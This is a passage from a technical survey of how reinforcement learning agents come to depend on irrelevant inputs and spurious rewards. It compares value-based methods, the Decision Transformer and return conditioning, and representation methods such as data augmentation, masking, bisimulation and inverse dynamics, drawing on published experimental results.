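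A penalty for uncertainty also can't remove a cue that is perfectly reliable in the data. If the agent in the corridor saw each cell with its colour a million times, the uncertainty of its value estimates would fall almost to zero. But the cell and the colour would still share the credit equally, so the estimates would be wrong after the colours moved.

### When the reward contains the distractor

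The agents so far had a correct reward in training. Often nobody can write down the right reward, and developers instead learn it from people's judgements. In preference-based reward learning, a person compares two recorded attempts at a task, A and B, and a model assigns each a total reward r. Training then makes the person's choices as likely as possible under the formula

P(person prefers B) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

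If B's total is 2 higher than A's, for example, the model predicts that the person will prefer B with a probability of 88%.

Tien and colleagues tested how well this works in three robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then trained a policy on the model's reward. They trained another policy on the true reward as a baseline.

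| Task | Model's accuracy on new comparisons | True return with learned reward | True return with true reward | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

The reward models were accurate on new comparisons of the same kind, but the policies trained on them were poor. Tien and colleagues found that the policy training hadn't failed, since in all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4.

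With the feeding robot, this happened because nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. If d is the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it, then rewards of −d and −|d| are the same for nearly all the data. Both give −30 when the spoon is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward, −|d|, is −20, while −d is +20. The learned reward used the signed distance, so it encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. The spoon's position is relevant to the reward, but the model had learned the wrong relationship between them.

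In Reacher, the correct reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the model's input also included true distractors, the arm's joint angles and speeds. The resulting policy folded the arm and spun it quickly. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors from the input, performance improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse the policy did. Accuracy on comparisons also improved slightly without distractors, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant. Across their experiments, however, that accuracy poorly predicted how well the resulting policy would perform.

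Exact Bellman backups remove a value function's dependence on a distractor only if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose a learned reward contains an unwanted term 0.01ξ, where the distractor ξ has a persistence of 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.99, the backups converge to a value function that puts a weight of 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.17, on ξ. This weight is correct for the learned reward, so averaging Monte Carlo returns would lead to it too.

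The unwanted term does more harm if the agent can influence ξ. If ξ is the weather, the term cancels when the agent compares actions, as customer demand does in Dietterich and colleagues' phone network. If ξ is the speed of the robot's own arm, the agent can get more of the learned reward by moving the arm faster, and it will do so if it follows an accurate value function.

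## Do methods without Bellman backups avoid the problem?

An agent can do without value estimates by learning to predict actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest such method, trains a policy to copy the actions in a dataset. Its targets contain none of the learner's own estimates, so backups can't multiply the weight of a slow distractor, and no maximum over actions can inflate the targets. But behaviour cloning copies bad actions as readily as good ones. The Decision Transformer tries to fix this by also giving the policy the amount of reward that followed each action.

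### How the Decision Transformer works

Chen and colleagues train the model on recorded trajectories in four steps:

1. For every step, they compute the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode, without discounting. Rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 3 give returns-to-go of 5, 5, 3 and 3.
2. They write the trajectory as a sequence of return-to-go, state, action, return-to-go, state, action and so on. A learned layer turns each item into a vector, called a token, and adds a second vector that encodes the time step.
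3. They feed the tokens from the last K steps into a transformer. K is 20 for most simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, with the largest weights on those that best match its query. This is self-attention.
4. They train the network to predict each action from the current return-to-go and state and everything before them.

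The user of the trained model chooses a target return, usually a high one. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target. If the target starts at 5 and the first two rewards are 0 and 2, the target for the third action is 3.

The return-to-go provides much of the link between rewards and much earlier actions before training starts, although Chen and colleagues credit self-attention with making it. When the agent picks up a key, the label for that step already includes the reward it will earn at the door, however far away the door is. The label is an undiscounted Monte Carlo return, so it also includes every unrelated reward in between. The added time vector also gives the model the current timestep, which could be a distractor correlated with reward.

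### Key-to-Door with an empty room

In Chen and colleagues' version of Key-to-Door, which takes place on a grid, the agent still needs the key to earn the reward at the door, but the middle room is empty. The training data came from random actions. These are the success rates:

| Method | 1,000 trajectories | 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Behaviour cloning on successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
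| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Behaviour cloning on all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

CQL, the only method here that uses backups, did little better than random, and ten times more data hardly helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that it can't carry values back over such a long delay. But cloning only the successful episodes worked as well as the Decision Transformer, even with 1,000 trajectories, of which only about 31 would have succeeded by chance. Knowing which episodes ended well and copying them is therefore enough for this task, without a model that links the key to the door through attention.

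Memory could also explain CQL's failure. The Decision Transformer saw the whole episode, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether CQL had memory or what network it used. If CQL saw only the current room, and the image didn't show whether the agent was holding the key, the empty room would look the same in both cases. CQL would then estimate the same value for both, and backups could carry no credit to picking up the key, however long training lasted. Cloning successful episodes avoids this problem because the agent picks up the key in all of them.

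In a second test, Chen and colleagues used the transformer as a critic by training it to predict the return as well as the action. Its predicted chance of success changed during an episode as the agent picked up the key or reached the door, and its attention weights were largest around those events. This shows that a transformer can learn which events matter from complete returns. However, they didn't train a transformer critic with backups for comparison. The middle room was also empty, so the model had few distracting events to attend to.

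### Moving all the reward to the end

The third test uses the Hopper robot and three datasets from the standard D4RL benchmark. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy that scores about a third as much as an expert. "Medium-replay" data contain all the experience an agent gathered while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data are an equal mix of medium and expert experience. Chen and colleagues moved each episode's total reward to the last step and set all other rewards to zero. The Decision Transformer's score dropped by at most 7 points on a scale where an expert scores 100. CQL's score fell below 10 on all three datasets.

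Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, changed the rewards in the same way but got very different results for CQL:

| Hopper data | CQL, original rewards (Chen and colleagues) | CQL, delayed (Chen and colleagues) | CQL, original rewards (Bhargava and colleagues) | CQL, delayed (Bhargava and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
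| Medium | 58.0 | 5.2 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| Medium-replay | 48.6 | 2.0 | 101.3 | 83.1 |
| Medium-expert | 111.0 | 9.0 | 109.7 | 42.4 |

Backups therefore do not always cause a near-total collapse, even in CQL on this robot. Differences in settings or data version presumably caused it. Delayed reward still hurt CQL in the later experiments, where its average across Hopper and two other robots fell from 83.6 to 40.8. The Decision Transformer's average hardly changed, from 77.5 to 76.6.

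But the delay also puts CQL at a disadvantage. The final reward now depends on the entire episode, so two robots with the same position and speed halfway through may receive very different final rewards because of what they did earlier. For a value function that depends only on the current state, this difference is noise that no current action can affect, much like a distractor reward. Discounting adds to the disadvantage, since CQL discounts future rewards and the Decision Transformer doesn't. These episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and with the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004.

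Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and also tested a maze task whose sparse rewards depend only on the current state and action. CQL scored 19.9 and the Decision Transformer 6.7, compared with 49.6 and 27.9 when rewards were denser. CQL did better in both cases and kept a larger share of its score when rewards were sparse. However, mazes favour backups for another reason, because a good route may combine parts of several recorded ones.

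On the benchmark's modified robot tasks, a much simpler method did as well as the Decision Transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns and trained an ordinary network to copy them. This method, filtered behaviour cloning, averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and beat it on seven of nine datasets with about half as many parameters. The gap between the averages is small relative to the variation between runs. CQL again scored 40.8, but every CQL score matches the one in Bhargava and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so this is probably not an independent test.

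### What else differed between the agents

Besides using backups, CQL differs from the Decision Transformer in penalising high values for unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues suggest that their model doesn't need such a penalty because it never searches for the action with the highest estimated value. This advantage is plausible, but it comes from avoiding the maximum over actions, so it would also hold over a method that chooses greedily from Monte Carlo values, which uses no backups.

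Memory made a large difference in Atari games. Chen and colleagues trained one version of the Decision Transformer with only the current step as context and another with the longer context but no return-to-go. In the scores below, 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player.

| Game | Full Decision Transformer | No return-to-go | No earlier steps | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 | 211.1 |
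| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 |

Removing the memory hurt performance far more than removing the return-to-go, even though the version without return-to-go is just behaviour cloning. So comparing this model with an agent that lacks the same memory can't show what backups contribute.

On robot-arm tasks, Bhargava and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They compared a Decision Transformer that had no memory with the same transformer without return-to-go. In a task that involved picking up a can, with mixed-quality data and sparse reward, the Decision Transformer succeeded 93% of the time and the version without return-to-go 49%. An ordinary network trained by behaviour cloning reached 65%, so the transformer architecture alone didn't help. CQL reached about 1%, but it also reached 0% with dense rewards, so the long delay between actions and reward can't be the only cause of its failure.

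### Luck mistaken for skill

A return-conditioned policy learns which actions came before a given return, but not necessarily which actions cause it. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Every trajectory with a return of 10 contains the risky action, so an agent asked for 10 always takes it and gets 3 on average. A value learner with enough data on both actions estimates 5 for the safe action and 3 for the risky one, so it chooses the safe one.

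Asking for a return of 5 would solve this, but someone would first have to know that 5 is the best average return available, and a value function estimates average returns.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for the policy that such a method learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

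Here g is the requested return and β is the policy that collected the data. The learned policy starts from β and shifts towards actions that were followed by g more often than average. In one of their examples, no request gives good results. A good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01, but the good action makes up only 1% of the data. Returns of 1 are then equally common after each action in the data, so an agent asked for 1 chooses each action half the time.

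They also prove when return conditioning does work. If at most a share ε of transitions are random, a share α of the data has the requested return, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average return over H steps falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

The program must also subtract each reward received from the requested return, as the Decision Transformer's does. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of 10. If nothing is random after the starting state, the bound is zero, and asking for the highest possible return produces an optimal policy if the data contain that return. Many standard benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which suits these methods.

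Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem in three environments with randomness. The scores are scaled so that the best possible average is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer failed at the gambling task, as the formula predicts, but did better than CQL at Connect Four against a random opponent, so randomness alone doesn't determine which method is better.

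ESPER is Paster and colleagues' own method, and it uses no backups either. It groups trajectories so that the group's label helps predict the agent's actions but not the random outcomes. It then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average return and trains a return-conditioned policy on these averages. In the gambling task, each group could contain all trajectories with the same action, so wins and losses would average out. Averaging returns, as a Monte Carlo value function does, removes the confusion between luck and skill without bootstrapping.

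### What the apples would do to a Decision Transformer

The same formula shows how distractor rewards would affect return conditioning. In Hung and colleagues' Key-to-Door, the apples in an episode are worth 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25. Suppose the agent collected every apple in every recorded episode, took the key in half of the episodes, and reached the 10-point reward in 80% of the episodes where it had the key.

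Without apples, only episodes with the key have a return of 10, so an agent asked for 10 always takes the key. With apples, the average return is 184, and a high return usually means there were many apples. An agent asked for 200 would take the key only about 55% of the time. If it were asked for 255, a return that fewer than 1% of episodes reach, it would take the key about 71% of the time. An agent trained with filtered behaviour cloning on the best 10% of episodes would take the key about 64% of the time.

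More data wouldn't change these percentages, but it would let a value learner average out the apple rewards, find the key's 8-point advantage and take the key every time. A return-conditioned agent doesn't do this averaging, so it is more vulnerable to distractor rewards than a value learner with plenty of data. This weakness didn't show in Chen and colleagues' experiment because their room was empty.

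### Joining parts of different trajectories

Backups can also combine good parts that never occurred in the same trajectory. Suppose some recorded trajectories start at A and pass through B, but then always take a bad turn and get no reward. Others start elsewhere, pass through B and take the good turn, which gives a reward of 1. Backups use the second group to assign B a high value, then pass that value back to A. A return-conditioned agent asked for a return of 1 at A has no examples to follow, because no recorded trajectory from A achieved it.

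Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a plane with a wall. In the easier dataset, some trajectories moved upward from the starting area and others moved from the left side to the goal. To succeed, the agent had to follow the first kind and then switch to the second. They made the task harder by adding what they call distractor trajectories, which led from the start in the wrong direction.

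One experiment compared two methods with backups, TD3+BC and IQL, with a return-conditioned method called RvS. All three used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, so this is close to a comparison of learning rules alone. RvS did almost as well as the methods with backups on the easier data, but failed when the distractor trajectories were present. TD3+BC also struggled with them. It imitates the actions in the data as well as maximising value, so it could learn to copy the wrong turns. These distractors are bad examples of behaviour, not irrelevant inputs or unrelated rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the original claim.

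Return conditioning can sometimes join parts of different trajectories. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, then used it to generate short routes to a goal. Its routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them combined parts of different walks. In that experiment, the model also predicted which returns were possible at each point and gave more weight to the high ones, so it didn't depend on a target return fixed at the start.

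Methods without backups can also learn very slowly because they need whole trajectories with high returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic problem in which the worse first action often leads to a small early reward, while the better one yields its full reward only after a long series of choices that rarely appears in the data. With 20 steps, fewer than one trajectory in ten billion has a return high enough to favour the better first action. A method with backups needs only enough examples of each transition.

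Real datasets can favour either approach. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that TD3+BC, which uses backups, was very unstable on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen when it had only 25 human demonstrations to learn from. Return-conditioned methods did better. With 5,000 demonstrations from an expert policy, the methods with backups improved.

### Noisy data and larger observations

Bhargava and colleagues also tested lower-quality data by doubling the dataset with data from random actions. The scores of both CQL and the Decision Transformer fell by less than 10% on average, but CQL's results were much less consistent than the Decision Transformer's. CQL lost nearly all its performance on one robot-arm task, while its success rate almost doubled on another. Plain behaviour cloning's scores fell most, because it imitates random actions and good ones alike.

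They also added random noise to the agents' actions during evaluation. With moderate noise and good training data, all three methods lost similar amounts of performance. With stronger noise and poorer data, CQL kept more of its performance than the other two, which fits the problem that return conditioning can credit actions for lucky outcomes.

One test of larger observations compared CQL, the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning on robots with 11, 17 and 376 inputs. On medium-expert data, performance fell by similar amounts for all three methods as the number of inputs grew. On the largest robot, Humanoid, CQL averaged 55.8 over three datasets, the Decision Transformer 43.2 and behaviour cloning 17.0. These results give no sign that larger observations do more harm to CQL, the only one of the three that uses Bellman backups. But Humanoid's extra inputs describe a different, more complicated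 body, so the test doesn't measure sensitivity to irrelevant inputs.

None of these comparisons adds the same distractor features to learners with and without backups. The cleanest test would train two critics with the same network and data, one on bootstrapped targets and the other on Monte Carlo returns, and vary the number and persistence of the distractors.

### Copying a policy that reacts to irrelevant inputs

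A method that predicts actions can depend on a distractor feature even with unlimited data. Suppose a good action pays 1 with a probability of 0.8 and a bad one pays 1 with a probability of 0.4. A lamp has no effect on either, but whoever collected the data took the good action 90% of the time when the lamp was on and 10% when it was off. Three methods trained on this data would behave as follows:

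| Method | Good action, lamp on | Good action, lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 90% | 10% |
| Return conditioning, asked for 1 | 95% | 18% |
| Value learning | 100% | 100% |

Behaviour cloning copies the reaction to the lamp exactly. Return conditioning starts from the same behaviour and corrects only part of it, because the bad action also succeeds fairly often. A value learner estimates each action's average return, which is 0.8 for the good action and 0.4 for the bad one whether the lamp is on or off, so it ignores the lamp. Because there is only one decision, a Monte Carlo value learner would do as well as one with backups. Value learners have the advantage here because they compare average returns rather than imitate actions. Return conditioning would also ignore the lamp if the good action always succeeded and the bad one never did.

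The agent's own history can be a distractor. On Brandfonbrener and colleagues' easier dataset, the Decision Transformer failed completely, although RvS almost solved the task. RvS received only the current state, while the Decision Transformer also received the preceding steps. In this task, the current state determines what to do, so the earlier steps are distractor features. But they reveal which kind of trajectory the agent is on, and in the data every trajectory from the starting area continued upward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failure to this history, which led the model to reproduce the rest of the trajectory instead of switching to the one that led to the goal. The architectures also differed, but this is the clearest case here of inputs a learner didn't need causing it to fail without backups. History was a large advantage on Atari, where the current frames don't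 always contain everything the agent needs.

Policy gradients don't copy a fixed dataset, but they can also give weight to irrelevant inputs. In the single-choice version of Key-to-Door, suppose the policy also receives an independent distractor with mean 0 and variance 1, whose weight starts at zero. The expected update to that weight is zero, but with the full variance from the apples, the average update over 80 episodes is typically off by about 1.4 in either direction. The expected update towards taking the key is 2. Ten such distractors would together receive a random update of about 4.5, more than twice the useful one. If the agent keeps collecting new episodes, later updates would partly cancel these random ones. But if a cue accompanies the right action in every training level, as in Song and colleagues' experiments with policy gradients, more episodes from those levels won't remove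 its weight.

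## Which changes to a value-based agent reduce the damage?

Agents without value functions can also learn to depend on irrelevant inputs, so giving up Bellman backups does not always solve the problem. Many researchers have instead kept the backups and changed the agent's inputs, features, rewards or backup targets.

### Varying the irrelevant part of an image

Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that should not affect their value, such as shifting an image by a few pixels, changing its colours or blending it with an unrelated photograph. The critic must still predict the same value for the altered image.

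A linear value function shows why this helps. Take a distractor ξ with variance 1, persistence ρ and a spurious reward weight w₀, and let augmentation add an independent random number u with variance v whenever the agent trains on an observation. The average TD update of the distractor's weight w is zero when

w₀ + γρw − (1 + v)w = 0, or w = w₀ / (1 − γρ + v)

This is the formula for an L2 penalty of strength v. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, augmentation with v = 1 lowers the multiplier on w₀ from about 17 to 0.94. Unlike an ordinary L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights, augmentation shrinks only the weights of the inputs it disturbs, so it works best when it changes the background but not the robot.

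The formula assumes that the next observation, which the agent uses to compute the target, is clean. Adding a separate random number u′ to it would leave the average update unchanged, because u and u′ are independent. But it would add γ²w²v to the variance of the target without protecting the agent any further. Covering both observations with the same random image would be worse, because the augmentation would then be a persistent signal itself, and the multiplier would fall only from 17 to about 14.

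In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) give two reasons why strong augmentation can make Q-learning unstable. It makes the targets noisy, and heavily altered images are hard to fit, so errors on them can dominate training and worsen the estimates for clean images too. The paper's method, SVEA, computes targets from clean images and trains the critic on a clean and an augmented copy of each current observation. The actor sees only clean images. In the linear example, mixing the two kinds of image equally gives a multiplier of about 1.8. This mix provides weaker protection but is easier to learn from.

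The designer still has to choose an augmentation that leaves the value unchanged. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an augmentation poorly matched to the task can interfere with learning important features. For example, changing colours at random could make it harder for an agent to learn to stop at red lights.

### Learning which pixels to hide

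MaDi, the masking method that Grooten and colleagues built on SVEA, adds a small network that multiplies every pixel by a number between 0 and 1 before the image reaches the actor and critic. The network has about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the agent's total, and is trained only through the critic's loss. Hiding a pixel that is needed to estimate value raises this loss, while hiding irrelevant variation makes value easier to estimate.

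The mask depends on augmentation to make irrelevant pixels vary. Grooten and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps against a plain background and tested them on unseen video backgrounds that also hid the ground. The average return over six tasks was 175 for SAC and 183 for SAC with a mask. With augmentation, which blended images equally with random photographs, the average was 481 without the mask (SVEA) and 664 with it. The mask raised the return from 327 to 758 on catching a ball in a cup but made no clear difference on walking.

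MaDi and SVEA were also tested on a real robot arm that had to point its camera at a red circle on a screen. Near the end of an episode, MaDi earned 1.95 points per step on the plain training screen and 0.74 with videos playing on it, while SVEA earned 1.18 and 0.47. MaDi earned more in both settings, but each agent kept about 40% of its reward when the videos appeared, so MaDi was no more robust by this measure.

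Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) start from the pixels that the critic already uses. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute how strongly each pixel affects the Q-value and keep only the few per cent with the largest effect. They add the following term to the critic's loss:

[Q(image, action) − Q(masked image, action)]²

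SGQN adds two training objectives to SAC. The first penalises the critic if its estimate changes when the less important pixels are removed. The second trains the image encoder to predict, from an augmented image, which pixels were important in the original. Over five tasks with unseen video backgrounds, SAC's average return was 126. It rose to 362 with the penalty alone, 375 with the prediction task alone, and 747 with both. SGQN kept about 80% of its training return with these backgrounds, compared with 23% for SAC, so the improvement was not just a result of higher returns in training.

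*PQDA* (Zhou, Wu and Tan, 2026) treats the robot and the background separately. A statistical model of each pixel's usual colours marks pixels with unusual colours as foreground. The agent then changes the foreground's colours at random and replaces the background with photographs. An added loss term penalises differences between the critic's values for the original and altered images, using the current policy's action for the altered one.

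As printed, the formula takes the action for the original image from the replay buffer, so it could push the values of two different actions closer together even if one is better. The accompanying theorem requires both actions to come from the current policy, so the implementation may differ from the formula.

Four tasks appear in all three papers, if Bertoin and colleagues' "Cartpole" is the usual swing-up version. The average returns in front of unseen videos, with the ground hidden, were:

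| Method | Reported by Grooten and colleagues | Reported by Bertoin and colleagues | Reported by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 141 | 131 | 131 |
| SVEA | 495 | 460 | 506 |
| MaDi | 600 | – | – |
| SGQN | – | 739 | 703 |
| PQDA | – | – | 896 |

The results for SAC and SVEA agree well, which makes the large gains credible. PQDA's lead over the best earlier method is smaller than it appears in the table, because SMG, which combines masks with several extra losses, averaged 861 in Zhou and colleagues' tests. On a fifth task, cheetah_run, PQDA scored 185 and SMG 303. PQDA's way of finding the foreground also suits a plain training background, because if a video were playing during training, its moving pixels could look like foreground too.

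### Why a mask can keep a misleading cue

In these experiments the training background never changed, so it could not correlate with reward. Training gives a learned mask no incentive to hide a cue that does correlate with reward. Suppose the brightness of a scoreboard pixel follows the correct value exactly. After the pixel is blended equally with a photograph of the same variance, half its variation still follows the value. Hiding the pixel would remove information the critic can use and could raise its loss. The black rectangle that Song and colleagues placed over Sonic's scoreboard worked without this information because people chose where to put it.

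SGQN could even strengthen such a cue. In the corridor with a sign and a brighter lamp, ordinary training gives the lamp four-fifths of the total effect. If SGQN kept only the most influential input, the lamp, its extra loss would push the sign's weight towards zero, and the critic's ordinary loss would raise the lamp's weight until the lamp had the whole effect. If the sign had been more influential at the start, the same process would have removed the lamp's effect. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN relies on reasonably good initial saliency maps.

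### Grouping observations by what they lead to

An agent can group observations that it could treat as the same, instead of choosing which pixels to hide. A bisimulation groups observations so that, for every action, any two in a group have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each group. They don't have to lead to the same next observation.

Suppose a video with 100 frames plays behind the four-state chain. States A, B and C can then produce 300 different observations. The coarsest bisimulation follows from repeatedly splitting groups:

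1. Moving forward from C pays 1, and nothing else pays anything. The 100 observations of C therefore form one group, and the 200 observations of A and B form another.
2. Moving forward from B leads to C's group, but moving forward from A does not. A and B must therefore be in separate groups.
3. Within each of the three groups, all observations now have the same rewards and lead to the same groups, so no further split is necessary.

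The video frame never causes a split because it affects neither the reward nor the next position. A clock that rises with reward doesn't cause a split either, for the same reason, provided the agent has seen each position at several different times. If position and time always change together in the data, grouping by the clock fits the data as well as grouping by position.

Exact grouping is too strict for learned features, so many methods use a distance instead:

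d(x, y) = difference in reward + γ × distance between what follows x and what follows y

With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always moves forward, the distance d is 1.9 between B and C, 1.71 between A and B, and 0 between two observations of A with different frames. The agent trains its encoder so that distances between features match d.

This makes the distance a second bootstrapped quantity, because its target contains the agent's own estimate of the distance one step later. If the agent compares individual reward samples, noise could also lead it to learn a nonzero distance between a state and itself. For example, if a state yields an apple worth 5 points with probability 0.3, two visits to it differ in reward by 2.1 points on average.

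Practical methods usually compare states by what happens under the current policy instead of under every action. This brings back the problem with the policy that goes forward when the lamp is on and waits when it is off. Its rewards depend on the lamp, so the distance does too. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that this can happen even with an optimal policy. For example, an optimal policy may use the lamp to choose between two equally good actions.

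### Most of the benefit came from other parts of the method

Luo and colleagues tested five methods based on such distances, along with SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP adds two prediction tasks to SAC, so its encoder has to support predicting the next reward and its own next features. They used 20 tasks with physical measurements as input and 14 with images. Varying the kind and amount of noise gave 370 settings in total. They ran each measurement setting with 12 random seeds and each image setting with 5.

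The distance method SimSR did best on most tasks with physical measurements, and RAP, another distance method, did best on most image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP were competitive on both kinds of task. DBC, a common baseline, was consistently the worst.

A closer look at six tasks with physical measurements suggests why earlier comparisons were misleading. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's features to a standard mean and variance, and measured the returns again. Averaged over the six tasks, they were:

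| Method | Learns distances | Predicts its own next features | Usual version | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR gained nothing from the added normalisation because it already normalised its features in another way. With normalisation, DeepMDP did as well as SimSR without learning any distances. Removing the prediction of next features from SimSR hurt its performance badly.

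Returns don't show how well an encoder ignores noise, so Luo and colleagues measured this separately. For each observation, they computed the distance between its features and those of the same state with different noise (P), and the distance to those of another randomly chosen observation (N). The "denoising factor" is

(N − P) / (N + P)

One study trained separate encoders on data from a single SAC agent, so every method saw the same states. It compared them using a score for noise removal, which is 1 if noise has no effect on the features. Encoders trained only with a distance loss removed some noise, but encoders trained only to predict their own features at the next step generally removed more. Adding a distance loss to that prediction usually brought no improvement.

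Luo and colleagues found that reward prediction added little to the denoising factor. This seems to conflict with Tomar and colleagues' finding that performance collapsed without reward prediction. But Luo and colleagues' separate encoders learned from physical measurements and did not have to support a policy, while Tomar and colleagues used images with natural videos.

All these agents used SAC's backups, so the large gain from normalisation suggests that much of their trouble came from feature scale and optimisation, and that an agent can fix it without giving up bootstrapping. The study provides less evidence about reward-correlated distractors, because none of its noise was deliberately linked to reward. Its noise in the physical measurements was also new at every step, which is the mildest kind according to the persistence formula.

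That formula doesn't predict difficulty well in images. Learning was hardly any harder with grey videos in the background than with a clean background, while pixel noise redrawn at every step was the hardest setting. The formula concerns the weight of a fixed feature, but an image encoder first has to find the features. Mixing the physical measurements and noise with a random matrix also caused large drops in performance, even though a single linear layer could have separated them.

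### Keeping only what predicts rewards and future states

VIBES, the agent that Freed and colleagues designed to resist distractors, learns groups directly and does not estimate distances. It replaces image reconstruction in a Dreamer-style model with two terms:

- **Reward sufficiency:** the features and the action should be enough to predict the reward.
- **Dynamics sufficiency:** the current features and action should predict the next features as well as the entire history of observations does.

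The second term compares the agent's model with a rival network that predicts the next features from the full history. If the rival predicts better, the features have lost information needed for that prediction. With an ideal rival, the term's average is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the full history doesn't improve the prediction and the agent's model is accurate.

On the Distracting Control Suite, the average returns over six tasks after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

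| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the rival network | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation method | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

The version with image reconstruction used the same architecture as VIBES, so most of the difference between 417 and 701 should come from the training objective. However, reconstruction did slightly better on walker_walk.

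VIBES improved most over earlier methods on reacher_easy, where it scored 930 and HRSSM scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods give too little weight to the target's position because the arm cannot move the target. VIBES has to represent the position because the reward depends on it.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the two sufficiency terms do not remove distractors by themselves. An encoder that preserved every pixel would also be sufficient, just as keeping all 300 observations separate is a valid bisimulation. A bottleneck pushes the encoder to discard information. The encoder's output has a fixed length and always includes a little random noise, which limits how much information it can carry. Their theory doesn't cover the bottleneck, and neither ablation in the table removed it.

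Other evidence suggests that the combination works. On a cube-lifting task with 88 possible indoor backgrounds, Freed and colleagues took an observation and found the others whose features were most similar to it. These had the same background as the original 8% of the time for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3. The rate would be about 1% if the background did not affect the features. But the two agents' returns did not differ significantly.

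### Using actions to find the relevant state

Inverse dynamics models learn features by predicting which action led from one observation to another. The features can omit a cloud that drifts independently of the agent, because it doesn't help predict the action.

Features learned only by identifying the action between consecutive observations can discard too much information. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can move left, move right or stay. Numbering the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough to identify each action, but it gives the same number to places three steps apart. Over three steps, it cannot distinguish an agent that moved right each time from one that stayed put. An agent that must identify the first action from observations several steps apart therefore needs features that distinguish more positions.

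Efroni and colleagues (2021) proved that an agent can use multistep inverse dynamics to filter out exogenous noise. Proofs of this kind assume that the noise evolves independently and that there are finitely many relevant states, as *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) notes. The method is also less likely to represent a traffic light that the agent cannot change. If the policy in the data reacts to a lamp, the lamp helps to identify the action, so the method may not filter it out.

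Li and colleagues propose a simpler operation for models that predict the next state's features. For each action, they subtract the average prediction over all actions:

effect of action a = prediction for a − average prediction over actions

Suppose moving left changes the agent's position by −1, moving right changes it by +1, and a cloud moves by 5 in either case. Subtracting the average change across actions leaves −1 and +1 for the agent and zero for the cloud. Dueling networks do the same with Q-values, which they split into a value shared by all actions and a separate advantage for each.

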